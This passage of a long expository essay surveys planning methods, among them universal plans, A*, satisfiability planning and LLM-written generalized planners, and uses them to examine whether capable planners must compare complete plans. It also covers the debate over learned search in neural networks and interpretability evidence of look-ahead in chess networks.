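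The dispatcher's problem is in between. To plan the rest of the round, she has to know both where the van is now and which customers it has already visited. For each set of customers visited and each possible last stop, a computer can keep only the order that gets the driver there earliest, since a driver who arrives early can wait. With 20 stops, this takes about 100 million steps, which a computer can do in seconds, while trying every order would take 77 years. The work still slightly more than doubles with each extra stop, as one might expect of an NP-complete problem.

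### A stored response for every situation

In the late 1980s, planning researchers argued about whether a robot could do without planning at run time. Marcel Schoppers had imagined a robot stacking blocks while a baby wanders around knocking them over. A fixed sequence of moves would not work, because the baby may undo any of them. He proposed a *universal plan*, which gives the robot an action for every situation it might face. His thesis, *Representation and automatic synthesis of reaction plans* (1989), contrasts such plans with ones that commit to a particular course of events. AI Magazine's *Vol. 10 No. 4* (1989) published the main dispute in four articles: an attack on universal plans by Matthew Ginsberg, replies by David Chapman and Schoppers, and Ginsberg's response.

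Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning*, defines a universal plan as any function from situations to actions that the robot can carry out immediately. "Stop and think" does not count as an action. If the robot has n sensors that each read 0 or 1, and every combination can occur, there are 2^n situations. If it has a actions and can take any combination of them at once, it has 2^a choices in each situation. So the number of universal plans is

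(2^a)^(2^n).

The robot might not need to store its plan as a table, because an electronic circuit could compute the right action from the sensor readings. Ginsberg therefore counts circuits too. A *gate* takes two inputs of 0 or 1 and produces one output. There are 16 types of gate, since each has four possible combinations of inputs and can give either output for each. A circuit with g gates has 2g + a connections to make, two into each gate and one into each action, and each can come from any gate or sensor. There are therefore at most

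16^g × (g + n)^(2g + a)

circuits of that size. Each circuit computes only one universal plan, so when there are fewer circuits than plans, some plans need larger circuits.

With 20 sensors and one decision, whether to act, there are 2^1,048,576 possible universal plans. Circuits need about 31,000 gates before there are as many circuits as plans, and those with up to 30,000 gates can implement fewer than one plan in 2^36,000. With 40 sensors, most plans need about 15 billion gates. Ginsberg concludes that the size of a universal plan will in general grow exponentially with the number of sensors. Accepting roughly the right action doesn't avoid this growth, because even deciding whether to act needs this many gates.

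Ginsberg also points out that a universal plan for stacking nine blocks to spell "fruitcake" has to cover more than 9! (362,880) situations. In his chess example, a player can plan to win the opponent's queen without working out every reply, but a universal plan must include a response to every position that could follow. If a baby kept moving the same block, Ginsberg would try something new, such as carrying both blocks together or locking the baby in the bathroom. His choice might depend on whose baby it was, and he sees no reason to expect a small circuit to handle such details.

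Ginsberg's claim is narrower than his subtitle, "An (Almost) Universally Bad Idea", suggests. He does not object to preparing for every contingency that is reasonably likely, or even vaguely likely. He also accepts approximate universal plans for tasks such as walking or playing a video game, where a quick response is more useful than a better but slower one.

### Most functions and useful functions

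The argument shows that most universal plans need enormous circuits, but the plan a robot needs for a particular job may be an exception. In the game of Lights Out, for example, a circuit for the 5×5 board would take the state of the 25 lights and output which ones to press. By Ginsberg's count, most functions of this kind need at least 16 million gates. But Gaussian elimination gives a rule for each light: press it if an odd number of certain lights are on. Each rule needs at most 24 gates that output 1 when exactly one of their two inputs is 1, so 600 gates are enough for the whole board. This circuit solves all 8.4 million solvable positions without comparing any plans.

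Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, makes this objection in general terms. Ginsberg's count is about arbitrary functions, so it would apply equally to any other computation. It would show that vision and business data processing are impossible, because the work would grow exponentially with the number of pixels or records. But real tasks have regularities that reduce the work enormously.

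The counting argument also applies to programs that work out their answers at run time. There are only about 2^L programs of up to L bits, so for most tables of 2^20 yes-or-no answers, the shortest program that reproduces the table is about a million bits long, however much time it has to run. Ginsberg noticed a version of this problem. His argument might seem to show that planning itself is impossible, because a computer running a planning program is a collection of gates. He answers that people evidently manage to figure out what to do, and that a machine might use their methods if the world is predictable enough. But as Chapman points out, a universal plan may also have a short description in a predictable world.

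To make the point, Chapman wrote a program called *Blockhead* in one day. It can copy any stack of labelled blocks, which is a harder version of the fruitcake problem. Its visual system can place a few markers on the scene, move them and report what lies under them. A circuit of 152 gates controls the markers and moves the blocks.

1. Blockhead puts a marker on any block, moves it down to the table and then jumps it to the right until there are no more blocks. The marker is now on the bottom block of the rightmost stack, which is the one to copy.
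2. It finds another block with the same letter and moves a marker up from there to find the top of whatever is on it. It puts the blocks above it on the table, one at a time.
3. It puts the block in place on the new stack, moves the first marker up one block and repeats the process until that marker reaches empty space.

With 45 blocks there are about 10^56 arrangements, and Blockhead acts correctly in all of them. It doesn't have to tell most of them apart, because it makes no difference which blocks are in the way.

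The 152 gates do not include the visual system, which read the blocks' positions directly from the program's data instead of from an image. Ginsberg had complained that an earlier solution by Nils Nilsson used sensors designed for the problem, including one that reported how much of "fruitcake" the robot had already built. This complaint applies less to Chapman's markers, which do nothing specific to the blocks world except read letters. But Chapman still relies on the visual system to find the right letter among 45 blocks.

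Blockhead, unlike a universal plan, also has a memory. Its markers stay where it left them, so it can respond differently to the same scene at different times. Chapman cites a result by John Tsotsos that a small amount of memory can reduce the circuitry needed for some visual tasks from exponential to linear in the number of pixels. Ginsberg's definition excludes memory because it makes the action depend only on the current sensor readings.

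### Plans as caches

Schoppers's reply, *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (1989), defends universal plans as a way to save time. He describes them as caches, which are stores of answers that a system has already worked out or expects to need. A universal plan stores reactions for whole classes of situations, which uses more memory but on average takes less time to produce a response. He says that Ginsberg argues for one extreme, using time instead of memory. Schoppers rejects both extremes but wants to use more memory than Ginsberg does.

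Suppose the dispatcher's software takes 1,000 seconds to plan a round and one second to check whether it has a stored plan. If it has one on nine days out of ten, the average time falls from 1,000 seconds to 1 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 101 seconds. The store needs to cover only the sets of customers that come up often, not every possible set. A chess network that has learned from earlier search results is similar.

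In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, Ginsberg (1989) treats the distinction between pure reactive plans and cached plans as common ground. Pure reactive plans specify an action for every situation, while cached plans cover only some situations and mainly store the results of earlier planning. Schoppers had shown that a certain way of organising the store could cut the time needed to find a plan by about 30%, but in his original article Ginsberg thought that most of the effort lay in deciding what to do when the store had no plan.

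Five years later, Schoppers (1994), in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, argued that even a plan for every situation can be fairly small. In a blocks world with N blocks and about N^N states, the size of his universal plans grows only as N³. For ten blocks, N^N is 10^10 and N³ is 1,000. The saving comes from *variables*, which let one rule such as "if there is a block on the one you need, move it to the table" apply to every pair of blocks. He also gives a general estimate. In a domain with w situations, the expected size of a plan with variables grows as

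(w / log w)^e, where e = 1 / log_p(p + (b − 1)v).

Here p is the number of preconditions of each action, v is the number of those that introduce a new variable, and b is the number of objects a variable could stand for. Without variables, v is 0 and e is 1. With two preconditions, one new variable and seven possible objects, e is 1/3. For 2^90 situations, leaving aside constant factors, this value of e reduces the estimate from about 10^25 to about 240 million. The size still grows exponentially with the number of facts, but much more slowly.

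### Small, fast and complete

Neither side had settled which planning problems have small universal plans. Jonsson and Bäckström treat the question formally in *On the Size of Reactive Plans*. They require a universal plan to choose only actions that are possible in the current state, and to report success exactly when it has reached the goal. They call such a plan *acceptance-complete* if it reaches the goal from every state where the goal is reachable.

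They prove that no universal plan can be small, fast and acceptance-complete for every STRIPS problem unless the *polynomial hierarchy* collapses. The hierarchy is a series of complexity classes that starts with P and NP and continues with classes of apparently harder problems. It collapses if all the classes are the same from some level on. Most complexity theorists think it doesn't collapse, but nobody has proved this.

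The proof adapts the translation that turned the parcel puzzle into a planning problem. In that translation, the rules contained the four lines of the formula, but Jonsson and Bäckström use the same rules for every formula with n variables and up to three variables in each line. The rules include a fact for each of the 8n³ possible lines, and the goal is to make all these facts hold. To represent a particular formula, they choose a starting state in which the facts for all lines not in the formula already hold. A single universal plan for these rules would then have to solve every such formula. No plan needs more than 8n³ + 2n actions, so if the universal plan were small and fast, following it would quickly show whether any given formula of that size was satisfiable.

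Karp and Richard Lipton had already shown that this would make the polynomial hierarchy collapse, though it would not prove that P = NP, because finding the right universal plan for each n might take unlimited effort. The result holds even though the actions in these problems never make a fact false and have at most two preconditions.

The difficulty disappears if the universal plan is allowed to be large or slow. A table with the right action for each of the 2^n states of n facts is very large, but a robot can find its entry in n steps by checking one fact at a time. Alternatively, a small program can work out a shortest plan from the current state, take the plan's first action and repeat the process from the new state. The program needs only polynomial memory but may take exponential time.

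The program has to look for a *shortest* plan, or it might never reach the goal. One can picture a small example from Jonsson and Bäckström as a man who wants to leave a room. If the window is open, he plans to close it and leave, and if it is closed, he plans to open it and leave. Either plan would work, but if he takes only the first step and then plans again, he will open and close the window forever.

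Their theorem therefore means that any planner that handles all these problems, including one that ranks plans, must use a lot of memory or a lot of time. The theorem does not favour planners that compare plans. Jonsson and Bäckström also point out that small, fast universal plans exist wherever a planner can find shortest plans in polynomial time. They contrast their theorem with an earlier result by Bart Selman, who showed that, on a similar assumption, some blocks-world goals have no small, fast universal plan that always takes the fewest moves. Blockhead does not contradict Selman's result, since it does not try to save moves.

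Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström (2000), in *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, prove that a restricted class of problems has small universal plans that use random choices and pick each action quickly, even though planning for that class is PSPACE-complete. The total number of actions may still be very large. In experiments, neither their randomised planner nor Graphplan, an established planning program, was consistently faster, and no single feature of a domain reliably predicted how well the randomised planner would do.

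### Where the counts still have force

The commenter so8res made a more recent version of the argument about situations in the comments on Raemon's post. A biologist can't write down a complete research plan in advance, because each experiment depends on the results of earlier ones. If there are 20 experiments with three possible results each, the plan needs about 3.5 billion branches. The biologist would also have to work out what each possible result would mean, which might require new concepts. Someone who thinks as they go has to interpret only the 20 results that occur, and so8res describes a reasoner as a way of compressing the full plan.

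Participants then discussed whether a superintelligent AI could write a book that would let a beginner beat the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. One commenter looked for an opening in which Carlsen's replies were predictable, but the best line they found had about a 20% chance of going as planned for six moves, and a typical game needs about 30. A book of memorised replies therefore looked hopeless. A book could also teach principles that apply to many positions, such as capturing towards the centre, but the participants disagreed about how much a perfect set of principles could achieve. so8res accepted that one could compress chess plans to some extent without including a full reasoner.

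If a domain has no structure to exploit, no short set of principles determines the right actions. For example, if the right action in each of 2^40 situations is unrelated to the right action in every other, a planner that has not stored the answers cannot deduce them. It has to find them by trial, like the person with the unmarked keys. In this case the counts support step 4, but they do not show that the planner must rank candidate plans.

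New kinds of problem are less extreme, because a planner usually knows something relevant, but they also leave it without a stored response. Chapman accepts that one of the best criticisms of Pengi, the video-game-playing program he designed with Phil Agre, is that it cannot handle some kinds of new situation. The dispatcher with the flooded district has no list of evacuations and no program that produces them, so she has to work one out. She could draw up several plans and compare them, or she could start with the streets nearest the water and work outwards, and the number of possible evacuations is the same either way.

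## Building a plan from parts instead of comparing whole plans

A planner that cannot look up its plan can put one together from pieces. It may then evaluate the pieces, or nothing at all, instead of complete plans. This contradicts step 4, according to which such a planner must propose candidate plans and test them.

Suppose a parcel has to go from a shop in a northern city to a school in a southern one. Each city has an airport and one truck, and a plane flies between the airports. At the start, the north truck is at its airport, the plane is at the south airport and the south truck is at the school. Each action moves one vehicle, loads the parcel or unloads it. The shortest plan has 12 actions, because each of the three vehicles has to go to the parcel, load it, carry it to the next place and unload it.

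All three vehicles can always move, so there are more than 3^12, or 531,441, sequences of 12 actions. Only 45 of them deliver the parcel. These 45 contain the same 12 actions and differ only in when the plane and the south truck set off to collect the parcel. A planner that tested sequences at random would need more than 11,000 tries on average to find one that works.

### Subgoals and constraints

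A planner can work backwards from the goal. Only unloading the parcel from the south truck can put it at the school, so the parcel must first be in that truck. The truck has to load it at the south airport, because loading it at the school would require the parcel to be there already. Only the plane can bring it to the south airport. The same reasoning leads back to the shop, where the parcel already is. At each stage, the planner only has to test whether the current subgoal is true at the start. If there were two planes, the planner would also have to choose one. It could compare them, or it could try the first on its list and return to the other if the first didn't produce a plan.

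The planner could also split the job into three deliveries: to the north airport, the south airport and the school. Each delivery involves one vehicle, which can move and can sometimes load or unload, so at most two actions are possible at any moment. That gives at most 2^4 = 16 sequences of four actions per delivery, or 48 for all three. Even with blind trial and error, the planner would finish quickly and never test a complete plan.

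Handling subgoals separately can add unnecessary actions. If the shop sends two parcels to the school, delivering one after the other takes 24 actions, while carrying them together takes 18. Subgoals can also interfere with each other. In the Sussman anomaly, a planner that puts A on B first has to take A off again before it can put B on C.

Constraints can rule out many plans at once. Suppose the plane leaves the north airport at noon, the drive between the airport and the shop takes 40 minutes, and each loading or unloading takes 10. The truck must drive to the shop, load, drive back and unload, and then someone must load the plane. That takes 110 minutes, so the truck must leave by 10:10. The planner can therefore rule out every plan in which it leaves later, whatever the south truck does.

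In *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), Wentworth thinks people mostly plan this way. His example is a grocery trip. The shopper has a full calendar but a dozen stores to choose from, so he first finds a free slot and then picks a store near where he will be then. He remembers that frozen food has to go straight home, so he favors a slot at the end of the day. He leaves the exact route for later. Wentworth allows that people may propose and test some options, but he thinks this adds little to their efficiency and does not involve whole plans.

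A commenter, Leon Lang, asked whether finding an open store itself requires going through a list of stores. Wentworth replied that trial and error is fine for small subproblems, and that most of the work is reducing a big problem to small ones. In the parcel problem, this reduction replaces more than half a million long sequences with 48 short ones.

Planning by constraints can still involve comparisons. The shopper starts with his calendar because it limits him more than the stores' locations do. The forum post *Searching for Search* points out that a search may consider constraints, such as threats in chess, instead of solutions. Researchers who look inside a network only for complete candidates could therefore miss a search.

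### Relaxing the problem, and A*

A planner can *relax* a problem by dropping some of its constraints, then use the solution to the easier problem as a guide to solving the original. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls leaves a straight line to the exit, and the length of that line is a rough estimate of the remaining distance. This kind of guide is called a *heuristic*.

A common way to relax a STRIPS problem is to let facts stay true even when an action would make them false. *The Metric-FF Planning System* (2011) describes how a planner can solve the relaxed problem from any state and use the solution's length to estimate the distance to the goal. In the relaxed parcel problem, a truck that drives to the shop is also still at the airport, so it can load the parcel at the shop and unload it at the airport without driving back. Each vehicle needs three actions instead of four, so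 the estimate is 9, while the true minimum is 12. The shortest relaxed plan is never longer than the shortest real one, because every real plan also solves the relaxed problem.

The *A\** algorithm uses such estimates to choose which partial plan to extend. It picks the one with the lowest sum of g, the number of actions taken so far, and h, the estimated number still needed. Suppose the north truck has driven to the shop. If it loads the parcel, g is 2 and h is 8, for a total of 10. If it drives back empty, g is 2 and h is 9, for a total of 11. A* therefore first extends the plan that loads the parcel.

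A* stops when the partial plan with the lowest total reaches the goal. Since h never overestimates, no other partial plan on the list can lead to a shorter plan. A* therefore contains an evaluator, but it mostly scores unfinished plans. If A* completes more than one plan before it stops, it keeps the shortest, but it can prove that a plan is the shortest without completing the others.

Good estimates can be hard to compute. According to *Scale-Adaptive Balancing of Exploration and Exploitation in Classical Planning* (2023), finding the length of the shortest relaxed plan is NP-complete. *Marvin* (2011) explains that the planning program FF instead extracts a relaxed plan, not necessarily the shortest, in polynomial time and counts its actions. This count can be too high, so a planner that uses it may return a plan longer than necessary.

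### Planning as satisfiability

A planner can also turn its problem into a true-or-false formula and give it to a satisfiability program. *A Good Snowman is Hard to Plan* (2023) sets out the standard method, which goes back to Henry Kautz and Bart Selman in 1992. For a plan of T steps, the formula has a variable for each action at each step and for each fact before and after each step. Its lines state that:

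- the starting facts hold at the beginning and the goal holds at the end;
- an action can happen only if its preconditions hold, and its effects hold at the next step;
- a fact changes only if some action changes it;
- no two actions happen at the same step.

The parcel problem has 18 possible actions and 13 facts. With 12 steps, that gives 12 × 18 = 216 variables for actions and 13 × 13 = 169 for facts, or 385 in all.

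The planner tries T = 0, 1, 2 and so on until the formula for T steps has a solution. Here the formulas for up to 11 steps have none. The formula for 12 steps has 45 solutions, one for each shortest plan.

Suppose the satisfiability program sets one variable at a time and begins by making "load the parcel onto the north truck at step 1" true. That requires the truck to be at the shop, but it starts at the airport. The contradiction rules out every plan that begins this way, before the program has settled the other 11 steps. If the program sets every variable without a contradiction, it has found a valid plan and stops.

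A planner of this type searches, but it never scores two finished plans or tests a complete plan that fails. It returns a shortest plan because it has already shown that no plan has fewer steps. It may score variables to decide which to set next. Other satisfiability programs start from a complete assignment and keep changing it to reduce the number of violated constraints, so they do compare complete candidates, though only faulty ones.

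Much of the work can go into formulas that have no solution. *Dsat* (2026) tests a satisfiability program on 38 blocks-world problems with 7 to 23 blocks. For each problem, the test includes the formula for the shortest plan and the four formulas for plans one to four steps shorter. Only 38 of the 190 formulas therefore have a solution.

*When both Grounding and not Grounding are Bad* (2026) presents translations whose formulas grow in proportion to the length of the plan, while the formulas of comparable earlier translations grew with the square of that length. Planners using the new translations solved some problems that leading search-based planners could not.

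### One program for a whole domain

*Generalized planning* is the search for a single program that solves every problem in a domain. The parcel problem is a small case of a standard domain called Logistics. A Logistics program can handle the parcels one at a time, sending a truck to collect each one, taking it to the airport and flying it to the other city if it has to change cities, and then delivering it by truck. If there are more parcels, the program repeats the same loop more times.

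Stein, Hodel and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection*, had language models write such programs for 17 domains. A model first wrote a strategy in pseudocode, a structured outline of a program, and used it to plan a few small tasks. An exact checker then tested the plans. One early Logistics strategy left out unloading the parcel from the truck before loading it onto the plane. The checker rejected the resulting plan, and the model added the missing step. The model then turned the strategy into Python programs, and the researchers kept the one that did best on six small tasks.

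The best set-up solved 82% of the test tasks on average. In 14 domains, at least one run in three with DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the models, produced a program with a perfect score. The researchers checked by hand that these programs solve every task the domain's generator can produce. Most of them loop over the goals and build a short plan for each. A conventional planner that searches with FF's estimate solved more tasks overall. But on tasks that both solved, the Python programs were faster 97% of the time, and their plans were only 10% longer on average.

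In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.6-Sol to write programs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs, and to prove that each program always returns a valid plan that reaches the goal. They obtained proofs for 12 of 13 domains, including Logistics. For the remaining domain, Transport, the program solved every test task but the model found no proof.

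The Logistics program doesn't need a checker for new problems because the proof already covers every valid one. But the researchers had to specify which problems count as valid, and they started with strategies from earlier work. The proof also doesn't establish whether the plans are short.

#### GenePlan

GenePlan, Murray and colleagues' system for evolving generalized planners, keeps a population of ten programs. It gives a language model some of these programs with their scores, and the model writes new ones that combine or modify them. GenePlan runs each new program on five to ten training tasks and scores it by the average length of its plans, with a large penalty for any task it fails. After ten new programs, it keeps the best ten of the twenty. It repeats this process for ten generations.

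The researchers tested the final programs on 30 tasks in each of eight domains. A program's score on a task was the length of the best plan any method had found divided by the length of the program's own plan, or 0 if it failed. GenePlan averaged 0.91. Fast Downward, a leading planning program, averaged 0.93 with up to 30 minutes per task, and programs that GPT-4o wrote without evolution averaged 0.64. GenePlan's programs took 0.49 seconds per task on average. Producing one took about 11 minutes and cost $1.82. In a domain about trading resources, the time saved in solving tasks made up for the time spent producing the program by the second task, but in one about hiking this took 355 tasks.

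When every program received the same score during design, the resulting trading program still solved all its tasks, but its plans were much longer, so its result fell from 0.92 to 0.19.

GenePlan solved no problems in Sokoban, a puzzle in which pushing a stone into a corner can make the goal unreachable. Its program tried to search for a solution, while Fast Downward solved most of the problems. Murray and colleagues conclude that domains without a simple general strategy still need search. GenePlan also failed in every domain when the researchers replaced meaningful names with labels such as "action1", so the language model was relying on prior knowledge of the things the names described, which may not help with a new kind of problem.

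A generalized program can also rank states at run time. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025), language models write either policies, which choose an action directly, or value functions, which score states so that a planner can compare the states that different actions lead to.

| Method | What it evaluates while solving a problem | What it ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Working backwards | Whether a subgoal already holds | Nothing, unless it compares ways to reach a subgoal |
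| Splitting into subgoals | The short plan for each subgoal | Nothing, if it takes the first that works |
| Constraints | Whole groups of plans at once | Sometimes constraints, to decide where to start |
| A* | Partial plans | Partial plans, by estimated total length |
| Satisfiability, setting one variable at a time | Partial assignments | Sometimes variables, but no finished plans |
| The proved Logistics program | No plans | No plans |

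### What Vendrov and Wentworth meant by search

Wentworth and Ivan Vendrov discussed these methods in an August 2022 exchange about whether training is likely to produce networks that search. The exchange began with the *compression argument* of Hubinger and colleagues. Some tasks require complicated behaviour, while training tends to favour simple algorithms. A procedure that searches for the right behaviour can be much shorter than a description of that behaviour, so training may favour the search procedure.

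The paper's example is a program that has to get through one long maze. With 10,000 left-or-right turns, writing down the route takes 10,000 bits, while a path-finding program of 300 characters takes about 2,400 bits. If training strongly favours short programs, training on this one maze could produce a program that solves every maze.

The argument depends on which kind of simplicity training favours. Hubinger and colleagues expected pressure for short descriptions to favour learned search, and pressure for fast answers to work against it. In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Vendrov argues against learned search on the grounds that a network can do only a fixed amount of computation for each answer, for example 50 sequential steps with 100 million multiplications and additions in each. Any computation it uses for search is unavailable for running a better direct policy.

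Short programs can be very slow. *Bogosort*, which Vendrov mentions, sorts a list by shuffling it until it happens to be in order. It takes one line to describe, but sorting ten items takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average. Vendrov concluded that a trained network might well be a set of heuristics instead of a search procedure. He made an exception for tasks such as random mazes, which have few regularities and so might offer a network no shortcut to learn.

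He used "search" to mean evaluating a number of candidates and returning the best. The more candidates a process considers, the more it counts as search. His central examples included A*, and his counterexample was a thermostat.

Wentworth answered that people on Vendrov's side were picturing generate-and-test, which is wasteful. He defines general-purpose search as a process that takes in any of a wide range of goals and returns a plan that achieves the goal or scores well on it. We evaluate the plan's consequences to find out whether the process works, but the process itself may do something quite different. He also gave two reasons to expect such processes in trained networks. First, there are general ways to produce heuristics, such as relaxation, so a planner does not need to learn a new set for every goal. Second, a procedure that accepts any goal can also be applied to its own subgoals.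 For example, a route-finder looking for a way from Los Angeles to Seattle can first find one to Sacramento.

Contrary to his post, Vendrov accepted in a comment that heuristic generators were a strong reason to expect something like A* inside trained networks. He thought the argument from subgoals was even stronger, but only for networks that can apply the same component repeatedly. A transformer passes information through a fixed series of layers, so, as *Searching for Search* notes, it would have to learn a separate copy of an evaluator for each layer that used one. This limitation matters less for newer language models that write out long chains of reasoning, because they run the same layers again for every word.

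Vendrov disputed the compression argument because he believed that training favours networks with small weights, which need not have short descriptions. He argued that if GPT-3 contained a short program, researchers should be able to shrink it 10 to 100 times, but they could shrink it only about twofold before its performance dropped sharply. Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, thought that a twofold reduction was substantial. He also had some mathematics suggesting that the networks with small weights may be roughly the same ones that have short descriptions. Vendrov said that proof of this would change his mind.

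#### What is left once the word is settled

Much of the dispute is about the word "search". Vendrov and Wentworth both think people compare few complete solutions when they solve hard problems. Vendrov guesses that they compare a few dozen, so he calls human problem-solving "not very search-like", while Wentworth uses human problem-solving as his model of search. Vendrov also objected that Wentworth's definition of search would include Gaussian elimination, which solves Lights Out without evaluating any possibilities. Turner suggested calling Wentworth's process "general-purpose planning", but Wentworth wanted to keep the association with algorithms such as A*.

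Oliver Sourbut, another commenter, proposed a definition between the two, in which search has to evaluate proposals but a practised solver may need only one. The solver thinks of a method, judges that it will work and applies it, though it would have considered others if the first had looked doubtful. Such a planner evaluates its proposal without ranking anything, at least on easy problems.

The choice of definition of search affects steps 4 and 5. In Wentworth's sense, any planner that can handle a wide range of goals searches, however it works internally. This makes it almost true by definition that capable planners search, but it doesn't show that they rank plans. In Vendrov's sense, a planner that searches does compare candidates, but we need evidence that capable planners search. An argument is invalid if it uses Wentworth's definition to show that planners search and then Vendrov's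 to conclude that they rank plans.

Training a network to handle many different goals with limited computation for each answer might produce a procedure that accepts any goal but doesn't rank plans. A satisfiability planner is already such a procedure, since changing the goal only changes a few lines of the formula. If training produces something closer to A*, as Vendrov came to think likely, the network would contain an evaluator, but it would score unfinished plans by how much work seems to remain.

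## How people and trained networks plan

The planning programs described so far show that a planner can avoid comparing complete plans, contrary to step 4. But their designers chose that method. People and trained networks may be a better guide to how capable planners tend to work, because nobody chose how they plan.

### Chess without search at run time

Hubinger and colleagues had expected in 2019 that a network playing chess well without built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like it.

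Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained networks of this kind. They took 530 million positions from 10 million games on the website Lichess. Stockfish 16, a chess engine that searches, estimated the chance of winning after each legal move, which gave about 15 billion scored moves. The researchers then trained transformers to predict the score from the position and the move. To play, their program uses the network to score every legal move and picks the one with the highest score. It doesn't work out the opponent's replies, or even the position each move leads to.

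The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, and 2299 against other programs. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, each of which requires a whole sequence of correct moves. AlphaZero, an earlier program, solved 95.6% of them with tree search, and Stockfish solved 99.8%. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data, so most were new instances of a familiar kind of problem.

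The program got a little help from search. In easily won positions many moves have almost the same score, and the program could keep switching between winning lines without finishing the game. If its five best moves all scored above 99% and Stockfish also evaluated the game as won, it played Stockfish's move.

#### Predicting the best move or scoring every move

Ruoss and colleagues also compared three smaller networks trained to predict different things. The first scored moves, as the large network did. The second scored positions, so the program had to try each legal move on a copy of the board and choose the one that left the opponent in the worst position. The third predicted Stockfish's best move and learned nothing about the scores of other moves.

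| What the network predicts | Puzzles solved, same games | Rating lead over the best-move network, same games | Rating lead, same number of training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A score for each legal move | 83.3% | 492 | 252 |
| A score for each resulting position | 77.5% | 257 | 264 |
| The best move | 65.7% | 0 | 0 |

Each position has about 30 legal moves but only one best move, so the same games gave the move-scoring network about 30 times as many training examples. When both networks trained on equal numbers of examples, its lead fell by half, to 250 rating points. With that lead, the stronger player should still score about four points in every five games.

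The training data could explain this result even if ranking moves doesn't make a program play better. A best-move label gives no information about whether the second-best move was nearly as good or lost the game. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that the gap would mostly close if the network learned Stockfish's preferences over all the moves.

The networks of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine, give some evidence on this because they learn from records of a tree search. According to *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), one recent version learned its move preferences from how often the search had visited each move. In a tournament Ruoss and colleagues ran, an earlier Leela network that chose moves directly had a rating of 2292, almost the same as their own largest network. Using Leela to score the position after each move raised its rating to 2418. The same change raised AlphaZero's rating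 from 1777 to 1992. Scoring the results of moves therefore still helped Leela, though less than it helped AlphaZero.

The best-move network also ranks moves, giving each of 1,968 possible moves a probability of being Stockfish's choice. The program then plays the legal move with the highest probability. The other program ranks moves by the chance of winning. Both rank single moves rather than plans, because neither compares sequences of moves.

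#### Where the search went

Stockfish produced the training scores by searching for 50 milliseconds per move, which took nearly nine thousand days of computing in total. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), about the Leela networks, describes the work of Ruoss and colleagues as distilling a search-based algorithm into a transformer. Stockfish did this searching beforehand, to prepare the training data, on positions from other games. At run time Stockfish needs about 1.5 seconds to score all the moves in a position this way, while the largest network needs 57 milliseconds on average.

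The network resembles the caches Schoppers defended, except that it also handles positions nobody has searched. It counts against step 4 if that step means a planner must explore alternatives for each new problem. It doesn't show that a chess player can become this strong without any search during training or afterwards.

Moving the search into training made play weaker. In the tournament, Stockfish had a rating of 2711, about 400 points above the network that learned from it. Leela rose to 2858 when it used its network to guide a tree search with 400 simulated continuations. Later networks play better without search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that the Leela network BT4 plays at grandmaster level in a single pass, and that it won all five games against a player rated above 2100. But the strongest engines still search. *Chessformer*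 (2026) describes a network design that added more than 100 rating points to the Leela engine, which then beat Stockfish in computer tournaments.

Ruoss and colleagues' networks played much worse when the positions looked less like those in training. In Fischer random chess, the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order. A network with 9 million parameters was rated 2054 against other programs in ordinary chess but 1539 in this version. The rules for moving pieces and winning are the same, so these games are somewhere between new instances of the same problem and a new kind of problem.

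### Look-ahead inside a chess network

A program with no explicit search procedure might still search, because its network could work through future moves in its layers. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues examined a Leela network that chooses moves in a single pass.

In one chess puzzle, White moves a knight to the square g6, where a pawn captures it. White's rook then moves to h4 and gives checkmate. The knight's move is good only because of the rook's move that follows, so a network that looks ahead should use information about h4 when it chooses the knight's move.

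The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version of it did not. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board, such as adding a piece, which greatly altered Leela's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network's. Then they ran Leela on the original puzzle and replaced its internal values for a single square with those from the altered board. If the correct move became much less likely, Leela must have been using information stored at that square.

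Replacing the middle-layer values for the third move's destination, h4 in the example, reduced the probability of the correct move from 50% to 13% on average. The square the researchers had altered and the first move's destination also mattered, for obvious reasons. Among the other 61 squares, the one with the largest effect in each puzzle had, on average, less than a third of the effect of the third move's destination, measured in log-odds.

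The researchers also traced how the information moves. Leela is a transformer, and it passes information between squares of the board through components called attention heads. One head often carried information from the third move's destination square back to the first move's. Setting that one attention value to zero, out of about 1.5 million, was enough to reduce a 50% probability to 18% or less in over a tenth of the puzzles. Other heads followed the movements of particular pieces. Blocking the ones that would show what the piece could do after the third move had an effect at least as large in 60% of the puzzles tested.

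Finally, the researchers trained a simple program, called a *probe*, to read the third move from Leela's internal values. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random weights. A probe can show that information is present, but not that the network uses it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) finds that being able to read a plan from a language model's internal values does not guarantee that the plan affects the output. For Leela, the evidence that the network uses the information comes from the interventions.

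These results show that Leela looks ahead along one line of play. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares several. Cruz (2025) extended their work in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and found that Leela could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately. He also found evidence that it considers several sequences of moves, though its behaviour varied greatly with the position. Considering several lines comes closer to step 4, but the network could still use them to choose a move without scoring each complete line.

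Look-ahead does not always decide the network's move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests on puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets" and argues that learned preferences can override what look-ahead finds.

All these puzzles are new instances of ordinary chess. The selection also favours look-ahead, because Jenner and colleagues left out puzzles that a weaker network could solve. Nobody built a search procedure into Leela's network, but it was trained on the records of a tree search, so it may look ahead because it learned to imitate a program that does.

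### Plans inside a Sokoban network

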